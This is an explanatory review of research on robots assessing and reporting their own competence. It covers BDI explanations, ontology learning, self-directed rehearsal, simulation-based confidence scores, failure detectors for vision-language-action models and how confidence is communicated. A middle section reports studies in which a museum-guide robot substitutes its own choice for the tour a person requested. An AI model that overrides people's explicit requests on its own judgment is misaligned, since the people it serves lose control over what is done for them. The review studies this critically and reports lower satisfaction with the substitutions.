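These rules also treat each condition as either met or not met. With a battery limit of 20%, the robot would set off at 21% just as it would at 100%, although the delivery is presumably riskier at 21%. A person who wants to know whether the chance of success is above 0.87 needs a numerical estimate, which these rules don't provide.

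### Asking about an unfamiliar object

The rules assume that the designers have already described every object. To deal with objects they left out, Chella's report uses an ontology, which is a structured store of concepts and the relations between them. For example, it might place "box" under "container" and treat the box on the floor as an instance of "box".

A robot can fill gaps in its knowledge by asking a person. When the robot detects an object, it looks up the object's features in its ontology and asks the person specific questions about any that are missing. Once it has all the features, it can treat the object as known and look for a plan that uses it. If the person can't supply the missing features, the attempt fails.

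This only works if the ontology already has a term for each feature. If a person tells the robot that a parcel is fragile, the robot can't use the answer unless its ontology includes fragility. The ontology therefore has to cover quite a lot before the robot can ask a useful question.

### Placing a new concept by probability

Chella's other method lets the robot place a new word in the ontology without asking anyone. It starts by comparing the word with every label already there:

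similarity = 0.7 × spelling + 0.3 × meaning

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The spelling score measures how closely the two strings of letters match. The meaning score comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree from general to specific. This score is twice the depth of the words' closest shared ancestor, divided by the sum of their own depths. If "kiwi" and "apple" were both at depth 8 and their closest shared ancestor was "fruit", at depth 7, their score would be 14/16, or 0.88.

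If the similarity to some label is above 0.9, the program treats the new word as an example of that concept. Otherwise it creates a new concept and has to find a place for it. For this it uses a Pitman–Yor process, a statistical model that people often explain with a Chinese restaurant. Customers arrive one at a time, and each joins an occupied table or starts a new one. The i-th customer joins a table that already has n people with probability

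(n − α) / (i − 1 + β)

and starts a new table with probability

(Kα + β) / (i − 1 + β)

where K is the number of occupied tables. Here α and β are settings that control how readily new tables form. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, suppose that three customers sit at one table and one at another. The fifth customer joins the larger table with probability 0.5, joins the smaller with probability 0.1, and starts a new one with probability 0.4. Large tables therefore tend to grow. Each table stands for a fragment of the ontology, such as "Processor" alone or "Device" and "Processor" together, so fragments that the robot has used often in a given setting attract more of the new words.

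A second calculation determines which fragment a new table gets. Each concept c receives a score for its fit with the new word w:

score = P(c | w) × log [P(c | w) / P(c)]

P(c | w) is the WordNet meaning score. P(c) is the share of WordNet's roughly 117,000 entries that belong to c, which measures how common the concept is. A concept scores well if it is close to the new word but doesn't have so many senses that it would be close to almost any word. The program rescales the scores and averages them over the concepts in a fragment. Averaging favours single concepts over longer chains.

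Chella tested the method on Pepper, a larger humanoid robot, by making its self-diagnosis software report a fault in a part called "cpu", which was missing from the ontology. "Processor" had the highest score at 0.047, followed by "Camera" at 0.032 and "Memory" at 0.017, so the program added the CPU as a kind of processor. In other tests, it placed kiwi under fruit, frog under animal and Linux under software, and it matched "cat" and "pencil" to concepts already in the ontology. Experts checked these results. The program also placed voltage under energy, which fits less well because voltage is not a kind of energy.

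The weights in the similarity formula make the program treat some synonyms as separate concepts. Even if two words have exactly the same meaning, their spelling score has to be above about 0.86 for the total to pass 0.9. "CPU" and "processor" often refer to the same part but are spelled very differently, so the program creates a second concept for a part it may already have stored. The report also describes a comparison with other methods for deciding where objects belong in a kitchen, using data from twelve kitchens, but gives no figures.

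The main limitation in the box case is that an object's category doesn't determine whether the robot can carry it. A robot that has never encountered the word "crate" might correctly classify a crate as a type of box and try its usual plan for boxes, but it would still need the crate's width and weight to work out whether it could carry it.

### Rehearsal

A robot can also acquire beliefs from its own statements. Seidita, Lanza and colleagues added a step called rehearsal to the Palermo design in *Can agents talk about what they are doing?* (2022). They took the idea from inner speech, the silent talk people use to plan and keep track of what they are doing.

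The mechanism is simple because Jason agents already send each other messages that change the receiver's beliefs. In rehearsal, the agent sends such a message to itself. For each action, the program now does four things:

1. It evaluates the conditions that should hold before and after the action.
2. It generates a message from the action, the related beliefs and the agent's desires.
3. It updates the agent's beliefs and desires with the result.
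4. It produces the justification.

Seidita and colleagues demonstrated this with software agents on a grid. A builder needs up to five units of each resource, and three collectors search for them. When a collector finds a resource that isn't on its list of needed items, and it hasn't been told that the builder has enough, it sends itself a message that the resource is needed. This changes its beliefs, so when it checks its rules again, a different rule applies and it takes the resource to the builder. When the builder announces that it has enough, the collector sends itself another message to delete the outdated belief.

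A programmer could have changed the collector's beliefs directly, without a message, but rehearsal has the advantage that the same message changes the agent's behaviour and informs anyone watching. In this demonstration, the messages appeared on a screen and no person took part. But rehearsal adds no new evidence about the world, so a robot that misread a marker and told itself that the box was on the table would store the false belief just as it would a true one.

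In *Agents Showing Self-Disclosure. A Preliminary Methodological Approach* (2023), Seidita, Sabella and Chella described the effect of rehearsal on the agent's reasoning as indirect. Rehearsal changes the agent's beliefs, which affect its later choices, but it doesn't yet change how the agent reasons. The paper then presents a method for designing such agents, using a scenario in which a robot and a person set a table together according to rules of etiquette.

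### What the Palermo group has added since 2019

Choosing another action has advanced furthest of the abilities that the 2019 paper left for later. Seidita and Chella (2023), in *Explainability and self-disclosure for robot ethical introspection*, describe a tool from their earlier work that simulates an action before the robot performs it. If the simulated outcome meets the conditions of the goal, the robot goes ahead. Otherwise it has to pick another action from those the designers supplied, so it does not yet invent new plans. The paper also proposes using simulation to examine whether an action is ethical, but presents this only as a model.

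Requests for help have advanced less than explanations. Chella's report describes questions about unfamiliar objects and lists asking for help as one possible response to a failed action. The papers from 2022 and 2023 develop the robot's explanations further but don't add a working request for help to the box delivery.

The Palermo laboratory has run experiments on people's trust in a robot that voices its inner speech. Seidita and colleagues explain that these experiments used a different kind of program, with fairly fixed speech so that participants would get consistent feedback. The experiments therefore don't test whether a BDI robot can generate good explanations by itself.

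### Choosing how literally to take a request

The 2019 robot gives literal help, so it does what the person asked or explains why it can't. The Rome group's robot, another BDI agent written in Jason, may also change the task. It models the user's goals and interests as well as its own abilities, and uses both models to decide how closely to follow the request.

*Redefining User Expectations* (2023), a study from the Rome group, lists seven levels of help. In the table below, a person has asked the robot to carry a box of books to a desk in one trip.

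| Level | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the person asked | Carries the box to the desk in one trip |
| Sub help | Only part of it | Carries the box halfway |
| Over help | More than the person asked, keeping their plan | Carries the box over in one trip, then unpacks it |
| Critical help | Achieves the result with a different plan | Brings the books in two trips |
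| Critical sub help | Achieves part of the result with a different plan | Brings half the books and leaves the rest |
| Critical over help | More than the person asked, with a different plan | Brings the books in two trips and shelves them |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves another interest instead | Leaves the box and fetches a first-aid kit because the person is bleeding |

With critical help, the person has to trust the robot both to carry the box and to recognise what they wanted. Taking two trips is fine if they just want the books on the desk, but not if they need the box kept closed because the books are a surprise present.

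A robot that sometimes departs from people's requests should therefore know how well it understands what they want. Suppose that acting on a correct guess is worth 2 points more than doing exactly what the person asked, and acting on a wrong guess is worth 3 points less. Guessing is then better on average only if the robot is right more than 60% of the time. The robot could estimate its accuracy by counting its right and wrong guesses, much as TRAVOS counts a trustee's successes and failures. If its camera deteriorated and it began to misjudge people, the estimate would fall and the robot could go back to following requests exactly.

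In the Rome group's 2021 simulated experiment, a robot learns how far to trust its own understanding of the user. *Human-robot interaction through adjustable social autonomy* (Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2022) presents a similar experiment as the first in a series of tests of the robot's design. In both, the robot's self-model includes its skill at reading people, alongside physical abilities such as grip and battery life.

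### The 2022 museum pilot

The Rome group tested the design on people in a virtual museum, with a NAO robot as the assistant. Choosing art carries little risk, but it suits the question because people can ask for one thing and still be happy with another.

In the 2022 pilot, 26 participants told the robot which artistic periods they liked and disliked and how much detail they wanted. The robot then used fixed rules to choose a tour. If the museum's curators rated the person's favourite period as highly relevant, the robot chose a tour of that period. If not, it looked for a highly rated tour in the same broad category, such as modern art, and then in a neighbouring one. If neither had one, it picked at random from the periods that the person hadn't rejected. Someone who asked for Cubism could therefore get another modern movement that the curators rated more highly.

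Eleven participants received the period they had asked for (literal help), and 15 received a different one (critical help). On a five-point scale, the literal-help group rated their satisfaction with the recommendation at 4.36 on average, compared with 3.00 for the critical-help group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.010). The researchers counted any score of 3 or more as positive, and 73% of the critical-help group met that threshold. But 3 is the midpoint of the scale. Seven of the 15 gave a score above it, and four gave the lowest possible score.

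The participants' ratings of the artworks, by contrast, averaged about 3.9 in both groups. People who didn't get what they asked for seem to have liked the art about as much as the others did, and to have objected to the substitution.

The comparison isn't a fair test of critical help, because the rules determined who received it. People got literal help if the curators rated their favourite period highly, and something else if not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attached they were to their favourite period.

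After the tour, the robot explained its choice, using its record of the request, the beliefs it had formed about the user and the rule it had applied. Participants could then answer the questions again, but only six did. The three who had received literal help didn't change their satisfaction scores. Of the three who had received critical help, one moved from 1 to 4, another from 3 to 4, and the third stayed at 4. This is encouraging, but six volunteers are too few to show that explanations make people more willing to accept a changed task.

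### A larger study with museum visitors

*Redefining User Expectations* reports a stronger experiment with 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome. Each visitor took two virtual tours, one with literal help and one with critical help, and the researchers varied the order. Because each visitor rated both tours, differences in taste between groups don't distort the comparison.

For literal help, the robot chose the most relevant works from the visitor's preferred period. For critical help, it could also choose works from other periods, and it weighed their relevance against how crowded their virtual rooms were. Visitors had told the robot beforehand how much crowding they could tolerate. The simulation represented crowding by disturbing the images and adding background noise to the robot's descriptions.

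After each tour, visitors rated the quality of the visit and the robot's choice on five-point scales. They also rated their surprise from −5 (strongly negative) to +5 (completely positive).

Critical help, in which the robot departed from the visitor's request, improved visitors' ratings of the tour by about 12% in the researchers' statistical model, but lowered their ratings of the robot's choice by about 9%. It also raised the surprise score by about 0.8 points. In the pilot, critical help also lowered ratings of the robot's choice, but it did not improve ratings of the tour.

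The 12% figure probably overstates the benefit, because it adjusts for people's satisfaction with the robot's choice, which critical help itself lowers. If ratings of the choice averaged about 4, a 9% drop would be 0.36 points, which, in the same model, is associated with a tour rating about 6% lower. The overall gain would then be closer to 5%.

The ratings also depended on the order of the tours. Visitors who received critical help first rated that tour clearly higher than the literal one, while those who received literal help first showed no significant difference. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the result as independent of order. Visitors may have preferred whichever tour came first, perhaps because the second was less novel. This would increase the advantage of critical help when it came first and cancel it when it came second. Critical help could still be better on average,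 but the study can't rule out other effects of seeing one tour before the other.

It is also unclear what visitors liked about the critical-help tour. The researchers attribute its success to the robot's understanding of needs that visitors hadn't expressed. But visitors had expressed their tolerance for crowding, and only critical help took it into account. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer pictures and less noise. A third tour that kept to the requested period but avoided crowded rooms would have distinguished between the two explanations.

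Unlike the 2019 demonstration, both studies had real people make requests. However, the robot always chose the tour, so participants never had to decide whether to delegate the choice. The researchers collected data on the robot's trustworthiness during the larger study but left the analysis for later work. The published ratings therefore don't show whether visitors who enjoyed an unrequested tour would let the robot choose again.

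## Estimating the chance of success before and during the task

The NAO's yes-or-no rules don't produce a chance of success. The simplest way for a robot to estimate one is to store a success rate for each part of the job and multiply the rates. If the NAO finds boxes 98% of the time, grasps them 95% of the time and reaches the right position 97% of the time, it can report a chance of about 90%. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) notes that Frasca and colleagues' robot estimates its chances from stored probabilities for simple actions.

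Someone has to supply those rates in advance, and each is an average over past boxes and floors. If today's box is unusually heavy, 0.90 is too high. The methods in this section try to estimate the chance of success for the task at hand.

### Simulating the task

A robot with a model of the room can simulate the delivery many times before it moves. Israelsen and colleagues use this idea in their method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. They assume the robot plans with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result and the points it earns. A planner uses this information to work out a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. They test the method on a problem in which a delivery truck has to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang catches it.

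The robot could simply report the average number of points it expects. Israelsen and colleagues argue against this because an average hides the worst results, and because the points have no fixed meaning. Designers adjust them until the robot behaves well, so an expected 500 points tells a user very little. The researchers instead compare the simulated results with a minimum that the user finds acceptable:

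outcome score = (gain − shortfall) / (gain + shortfall)

The gain is the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting any result below it as zero. The shortfall is the average amount by which results miss the minimum, counting any result above it as zero. The score runs from −1, when every simulation misses the minimum, to 1, when every simulation exceeds it. (The full formula has a setting that makes the score change faster or slower around zero. This is the simplest case.)

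For the box, the earlier example gave a delivery a value of 10, a drop −20, and carrying the box oneself 6. The person's minimum is therefore 6. Suppose the robot simulates 100 deliveries and drops the box in five:

- gain = 0.95 × (10 − 6) = 3.8
- shortfall = 0.05 × (6 + 20) = 1.3
- outcome score = (3.8 − 1.3) / (3.8 + 1.3) = 0.49

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, turned such scores into words for an experiment with people. Scores from −0.25 to 0.25 are "fair", scores from there up to 0.75 are "good", and higher ones are "very good". Negative scores have matching labels, "bad" and "very bad". The robot would therefore report good confidence in delivering the box. (The formula printed in the 2022 paper cannot give a negative score when the minimum is zero, although the labels require one, so this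 example uses the 2025 version.)

The label depends heavily on the minimum. The 2022 experiment fixed it at zero. With the values from the box example, the same simulations give these results:

| Deliveries in 100 simulations | Score with a minimum of 0 | Score with a minimum of 6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.33 (good) | −0.24 (fair) | Carry it oneself |
| 90 | 0.64 (good) | 0.16 (fair) | Delegate |
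| 95 | 0.81 (very good) | 0.49 (good) | Delegate |

The gain minus the shortfall equals the average result minus the minimum. If the minimum is the value of carrying the box oneself, the score is positive exactly when delegating is better on average. With a minimum of zero, the robot reports good confidence at 80 deliveries, even though the person would do better to carry the box. Even with the right minimum, the robot reports "fair" confidence at both 80 and 90 deliveries, so the person would also need to know whether the score was above or below zero.

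The score also handles rare disasters badly. Suppose the box holds the borrowed microscope, a drop would mean a loss of 500, and the robot drops one box in 400. The outcome score is 0.52, or "good", although a person who refuses to risk losing more than 100 would never delegate the task. In practice the robot would probably report even more confidence, because a set of 100 simulations has about a 78% chance of containing no drops, which would make the shortfall zero and the score 1.

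### Telling a bad plan from a hard task

A low outcome score can mean the task is hard or the robot has a poor plan for it. In an example from Israelsen and colleagues, a truck had several routes to its destination on an easy road network. When the planner had not finished its calculation, every simulated trip ended below zero and the outcome score was −1. This was correct for that plan, but a user might conclude that nobody could make the delivery, when the planner only needed more time.

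The researchers therefore give the planner a separate score, called solver quality. They choose a slower planner that they trust and run it in advance on many example tasks. A program then learns to predict the trusted planner's results from features of the task, such as the number of intersections. When the truck receives a new task, it simulates its own plan and compares the results with this prediction, so it doesn't need to run the slow planner. A score of 1 means the two planners do equally well, a score near 0 means the truck's planner is much worse, and a score near 2 means it is much better.

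In one test, planners that searched six to ten moves ahead on a network with 13 intersections did about as well as a trusted planner that searched nine. On a network with 45 intersections, planners that searched seven or ten moves ahead did far worse than a trusted planner that searched 25. A robot whose planner works well in a small office might therefore plan badly in a warehouse, and this score could reveal the problem before the robot sets off.

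Planning further ahead doesn't always help, however. On the larger network, a planner that searched only one move ahead scored 0.83. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that looking slightly further ahead made the truck hesitate in order to avoid the gang, so it lost points for loitering.

Outcome assessment and solver quality are the only two of the method's five factors that the researchers have worked out in full. The other three are harder to compute:

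- **Model and data validity** asks how well the robot's model matches the world. The robot could compare its model with records of past deliveries, but it has no such records before its first delivery in a new building.
- **Alignment with user intent** asks whether the robot has understood what the person wants. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking that a model includes everything the user cares about.
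- **Historical performance** would use the robot's experience of similar tasks, and possibly that of other robots, much as TRAVOS combines records from several sources.

In *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2022) assumed, when studying the two finished factors, that the robot had understood the user perfectly and had a perfect model of the task. A high outcome score therefore means that the robot will probably succeed if its model is right.

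### Reassessing after a surprise

Even a good simulation can go out of date during the task, for example because someone has moved a chair into the robot's path. Repeating the simulations every second would keep the estimate current but take a lot of computing. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) have the robot repeat them only when its observations depart from its predictions. Their algorithm, event-triggered generalized outcome assessment (ET-GOA), uses a version of the outcome score that also works for results other than points, such as delivery time.

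1. Before the task, the robot simulates it and reports a confidence score. It also stores the readings that the simulations predict for each moment.
2. During the task, it compares each real reading with the stored prediction.
3. If a reading is surprising enough, the robot simulates the rest of the task from its current state, reports a new score and replaces the stored predictions.

The test for surprise uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all readings less likely than the one the robot got. The index ranges from near 0 for a very unexpected reading to near 1 for a reading close to what the model predicted. Suppose the simulations predict that the NAO will have walked 2 metres after ten seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If it has walked 1.8 metres, the index is about 0.32. If it has walked only 1.6 metres, the index is just under 0.05, the threshold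 that Conlon and colleagues used, so the robot reassesses.

The robot can monitor several readings and use the lowest of their indices. This catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. Even if the model is exactly right, the index for any one reading will fall below 0.05 in 5% of checks. With three independent readings, at least one index will fall below 0.05 in about 14% of checks.

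Conlon and colleagues tested ET-GOA on a simulated robot that delivered cargo to one of three places while avoiding craters and patches of dust. The robot used its confidence scores to choose a destination and made 100 attempts in each condition. When the obstacles did not move, assessing once at the start worked as well as ET-GOA, and both beat a random choice. When the obstacles moved after ten steps, ET-GOA led to significantly more deliveries than either alternative. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence fell when the researchers added obstacles and rose when they removed them. A person who took over a difficult stretch can learn from such a rise that it is safe to hand the task back.

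*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* examines how much computing time the method takes, using a Jackal, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal within 60 seconds of driving. In simulation, the researchers tried seven thresholds from 0 to 1. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments, which reduced the error in the robot's confidence (correlation −0.75) but took more computing time (correlation 0.86).

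In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, checking for surprise took 0.003 seconds on average, while a reassessment took about 46 seconds, even with only ten simulations. The paper does not count this time toward the 60-second limit. During a reassessment, a robot carrying a box would have to stand still for most of a minute or keep walking with an out-of-date estimate. Ten simulations also give only a rough estimate, since a robot that fails one time in ten would succeed in all ten about 35% of the time.

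The error in this experiment is the difference between the robot's latest score and the score it would have had if it reassessed at every step. Both scores came from the same simulator, so the result shows that ET-GOA can approximate constant reassessment, but not how often the robot succeeded when it reported high confidence.

The researchers also tested the surprise check on a real Jackal, with 20 runs in each condition. Readings matched the predictions less well when the robot drove over sandbags missing from its model, or met an unexpected cardboard box, than when the model included the sandbags. Markers on the obstacles helped the robot identify them and add them to its model.

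Without such help, a reassessment may be no better than the original estimate. If a worn wheel slows the robot, its position will differ surprisingly from the prediction, but the robot may be unable to detect the cause. It will then simulate the rest of the trip as if the wheel were undamaged and may report high confidence again. The repeated surprises would be a better warning than the new confidence score.

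### Checking the designers' assumptions

The battery rule checks one assumption, that the robot has enough charge to walk. Cao and colleagues extend this approach to all the assumptions a robot's designers made, and use the results to estimate its chance of finishing on time. They call the method assumption-alignment tracking.

One of their test robots was a simulated vehicle that used an overhead camera to drive to its charger. Its designers had assumed, among other things, that the camera image was clear, that nothing else in the room was the same colour as the charger, and that the wheels turned at the expected speed. For most such assumptions, the researchers wrote a small program called an alignment checker, which measures how well the assumption holds. They also wrote progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered, and can reveal problems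 that no alignment checker tests for.

The robot then compares its current readings with readings from past runs, some of which took place in bad conditions. For each moment in a past run, it knows how long the rest of the task should have taken according to the plan and how long it really took. The ratio of real to planned time is η (eta), which it uses to correct the current plan:

estimated total time = time so far + planned remaining time × η

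Suppose the NAO has been walking for 40 seconds, the plan allows another 50, and the person wants the box within 120 seconds. The robot finds the five past moments with the most similar readings, and their ratios are 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 2.0 and 2.5. These give total times of 95, 105, 110, 140 and 165 seconds. Three of the five are within the limit, so the chance of success is 0.6 if all five count equally. The actual method gives more weight to moments that are more similar.

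Cao and colleagues tested this on the simulated vehicle, on a second simulated robot in a maze, and on a real Sawyer robot arm that had to arrange nine blocks within 300 seconds. In the vehicle's four mazes, the number of violated assumptions per unit of time correlated at 0.78 to 0.89 with how long the task took. In all three cases, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did so much earlier for the vehicle and the arm, because an overhead camera showed the whole workspace from the start, while the second simulated robot could sense only its immediate surroundings.

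The evidence from the real arm comes from 30 training runs and 30 test runs. Each set had ten runs in normal conditions and 20 with altered camera settings, so the training covered the same kind of problem as the test. The vehicle's training and testing used different mazes, but again the same kinds of faults.

Sudden changes show more clearly where the method fails. When the researchers added noise to the vehicle's camera image after 60 seconds, the estimate based on alignment checkers dropped at once. The one based on progress took much longer to fall because the robot had done well up to then. But when they damaged the vehicle's wheels so badly that it drove in circles, the robot went on predicting success for some time. It detected the violated assumptions but had no past run with such severe damage to compare them with.

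In a trial with the real arm, a person moved each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for unexpected movement didn't work properly, so the alignment checkers kept predicting success. The progress checkers detected the lack of progress, and the estimates that used them predicted failure after 30 to 40 seconds. These two trials support using both kinds of checker, although progress checkers can detect a problem only after it has slowed the robot.

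The method also takes a lot of work. The vehicle's control program had about 1,100 lines of code, while the program that assessed it had more than 2,700. The researchers found that checking only the assumptions about sensors worked nearly as well for the vehicle, but they don't expect the same subset to be best for every robot. Designers who use other people's software may not know which assumptions it depends on.

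The checkers also help the person work out why the estimate changed. For example, if it falls just after the camera checker reports a dark image, the person can try turning on a light.

### Confidence in learned controllers

Designers can't list the assumptions of a program they didn't write by hand. Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The network learns from human demonstrations of many tasks. It can respond to "put the box on the desk" even if no programmer wrote a plan for that job, but it usually doesn't report how likely it is to succeed.

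*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), by Zollo and Zemel, applies the standard definition of calibration to these models. If C is the confidence that the robot reports and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the robot is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value of c. For example, out of all the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence, it should complete 80%. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* finds that these models are miscalibrated in practice and proposes two corrections. Prompt ensembles combine the model's confidence over several wordings of the same instruction. Action-wise Platt scaling fits a curve that converts raw confidence into a more accurate probability, with a separate curve for each part of the movement. Both leave the model itself unchanged.

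Other researchers try to detect failures as they develop. They usually evaluate a detector by its area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC depends only on how the runs rank, so a detector with a high AUC may still be badly calibrated. Its warning score can't be compared with a threshold such as 0.87 until someone measures how often runs with that warning score succeed.

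*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) presents a detector that can be added to an existing model. Before choosing a movement, the model converts the images, the instruction and the arm's position into a long list of numbers. SentryVLA stores these lists from demonstrations or successful runs. During a new task, it measures how far the current list is from the stored ones, allowing for how much the numbers normally vary. A large distance suggests that the robot is in an unfamiliar situation.

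When a model can propose several movements for the same situation, SentryVLA also predicts how far each would be from what a demonstrator did and selects the closest. On ten simulated object-handling tasks, this raised the success rate of the π₀ (pi-zero) model from 56% to 73%. SentryVLA also gives an upper limit on the difference from the demonstrator, which should hold 90% of the time. This 90% is not the chance of completing the task, because a robot can copy most movements closely and still drop the box.

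To test failure detection, Lyu and colleagues collected 600 runs of π₀ on these tasks, of which 259 failed. The situation score had an AUC of 0.922, and combining it with the movement score raised this to 0.937. The model's own confidence in its outputs did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.494. For a second model, OpenVLA-OFT, the situation score reached 0.863, only slightly better than the model's own confidence at 0.832. The situation score classified 93.4% of that model's runs correctly, but only 26 of the 600 runs failed, so a detector that never gave a warning would have been right 95.7% of the time.

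The results were much weaker on other kinds of task. Lyu and colleagues compared SentryVLA with two earlier detectors, SAFE and FAIL-Detect, on four sets of simulated tasks. The table gives the AUC for tasks the researchers held back when setting up the detectors. For SAFE, it shows the simpler of two versions.

| What varies between tasks | Success rate of π₀ | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | SentryVLA, both scores |
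|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 56.8% | 0.929 | 0.904 | 0.970 |
| Layout | 74.0% | 0.509 | 0.549 | 0.581 |
| Goal | 81.8% | 0.630 | 0.497 | 0.599 |
| Longer, mixed tasks | 43.4% | 0.683 | 0.473 | 0.741 |

When the layout varied, π₀ failed about a quarter of the time and no detector did much better than guessing. A detector's AUC from one test is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another job. For example, an AUC of 0.97 from a test in which the objects varied may not hold for a robot carrying boxes through rooms with different furniture.

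Lyu and colleagues also used a real UR5 robot arm. Over 240 runs of six tasks, half of them failures, the situation score had an AUC of 0.912 and the movement score 0.759. In another test, they gave the arm tasks at the edge of its reach. Without SentryVLA, the arm's protective system had to stop it in all 20 trials. With SentryVLA, the protective system had to stop it in four trials, and the detector halted it beforehand in the other 16. Halting the arm early is useful for safety, but a person still has to finish the task.

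### When the robot's model is wrong

The methods need different information and give their estimates at different times. Each can also be confidently wrong.

| Method | What it needs | When it gives an estimate | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | A model of the task and the user's minimum | Mainly before; also during or after, from real records | The model is wrong, or rare losses are missing from the simulations |
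| Solver quality | A trusted planner and example tasks | Mainly before | The trusted planner is poor, or the new task is unlike the examples |
| ET-GOA | A simulator and predictions for each moment | Before, and again after a surprise | No monitored reading changes, or the robot can't correct its model |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | Checkers and records of past runs | From the start and throughout | An assumption has no checker, or conditions are unlike any past run |
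| SentryVLA | Access to the network's internal numbers and examples of normal runs | During | The failure looks like a normal run |

Suppose the NAO's model lists every box of a certain size as weighing 500 grams, but today's box is full of books and weighs much more. The robot simulates 100 deliveries with the wrong weight, succeeds in all of them and gets an outcome score of 1. Solver quality is also high, because the plan would be excellent for a light box. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be an estimate for a 500-gram box.

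ET-GOA would not reassess until the robot picked up the box and began to walk more slowly than predicted. The new simulations would start from the robot's real position but still use a weight of 500 grams. They would give a realistic score only if the robot could measure the weight, or at least infer from its slow progress that something in the model was wrong.

Assumption-alignment tracking could detect the problem as soon as the robot lifted the box if the designers had written a checker for weight and the robot had records of carrying heavy boxes. Otherwise, it would rely on the progress checkers. SentryVLA might not react at first because a closed box of books looks the same as an empty one. It could give a warning once the arms sagged or the robot leaned, if nothing similar had happened in its successful runs.

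In this example, a test lift would be the most useful addition. If the NAO raised the box a few centimetres and measured the load on its motors, it could correct its value for the weight before simulating the delivery. The person would then get a better estimate of the chance of success before the robot carried the box.

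## Reporting confidence to the person who decides

Suppose the NAO has lifted the box, corrected its value for the weight and simulated 100 deliveries, of which 95 succeeded. It must now report its confidence to the person at the desk, and the report can fail to inform them even if the estimate is right. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* therefore distinguishes the robot's self-assessment, its communication of the result and the person's understanding of it.

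### Words or numbers

A person can easily compare a number with a threshold. If delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 0.87, a person told that the chance is "95 in 100" knows to delegate, but would have to guess if told only that it is "good".

But the number has to be a chance of success. In the earlier example, 95 deliveries in 100 gave an outcome score of 0.49. A person who sees "confidence 0.49" will probably think the robot fails about half the time. Israelsen and colleagues point out that their scores are not probabilities of success, because a robot can be very likely to succeed and still only just meet the standard.

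If the robot reports its confidence in words, the person doesn't have to learn a scale, and the words can refer to what the person wants. In the 2022 experiment by Conlon and colleagues, "very good" meant that the robot expected to greatly exceed the user's expectations. People still have to be told what the words mean. The researchers explained the labels to participants and quizzed them briefly before they started.

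The definitions can also change from one system to the next. In the 2022 experiment, "very good" began seven eighths of the way up the scale, but in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, by the same three researchers, it began at three quarters. A robot with a score four fifths of the way up would report "good" confidence in the first system and "very good" in the second.

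For the box, it is probably sensible to give both words and numbers, for example "good confidence, 95 of 100 simulated deliveries". The experiments below don't settle this, because none of them compared the two.

### One score or several

A single score is quick to read. Israelsen and Ahmed suggest a total score that users can break down into its factors when they want to know more. Nobody has settled how to calculate it. Israelsen and colleagues describe two simple options, listing every factor or reporting only the worst one.

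Reporting the worst factor is cautious, but the two factors the researchers have worked out use different scales. An outcome score of 0.5 means good confidence, while a solver-quality score of 0.5 means the robot's planner does worse than the trusted one. Designers would have to convert both scores to a common scale before choosing the lower.

A single low score doesn't show whether the task is hard or the plan is poor. A low solver score also makes the outcome score less reliable, because the robot simulated a poor plan, but a low outcome score has no such effect on the solver score. A short report could therefore give the outcome first and mention the planner only when something is wrong with it.

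### Asking the robot

In a spoken dialogue, the person can ask for whatever information they need. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated this on a NAO robot called Dempster. An instructor asked whether it knew how to dance, how it would do it and how likely it was to succeed. The robot answered yes, listed seven movements and gave a probability of 0.9. The instructor started the dance, paused it, and asked for the current, previous and next steps. After the dance, the instructor asked for the probability again, and it had risen to 0.91667.

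The program stores each action with its steps, the conditions it needs and a success rate. To answer whether it can dance, the program looks for an action that achieves this goal. If the action has no success rate yet, the program multiplies the rates of the steps, using 0.5 for any basic movement it has never tried. While it dances, it records its progress in a tree of actions and looks up the current step there.

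The tree has several levels, so a question like "What are you doing?" can have several correct answers. A NAO robot carrying a box could answer that it is delivering the box, walking to the desk or moving its left leg. Frasca and colleagues had the robot answer from the top level of steps, but expected that in longer jobs the right level would depend on who is asking and why.

The figure of 0.91667 is far more precise than the evidence supports. If the original 0.9 counted as five earlier attempts, one more success would raise it to this figure. "About nine in ten" would have been just as informative, both before and after the dance.

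These figures also describe the robot's general ability, without accounting for its surroundings. Frasca and colleagues call this a shortcoming, since picking something up is harder in a cluttered place. Midway through the dance, the robot would still have given the probability for the whole dance. A general figure helps someone decide whether to use a robot for deliveries at all, but it is less useful for deciding about a particular delivery.

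A later system from the same laboratory, described in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024), keeps separate success rates for different contexts. The researchers used a Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, and created one such context by jamming its gripper with a piece of plastic. When an action fails unexpectedly, the robot looks for the context that best fits recent events and uses that context's success rates to predict how its other actions will go. It can then reject an instruction that is certain to fail and propose another.

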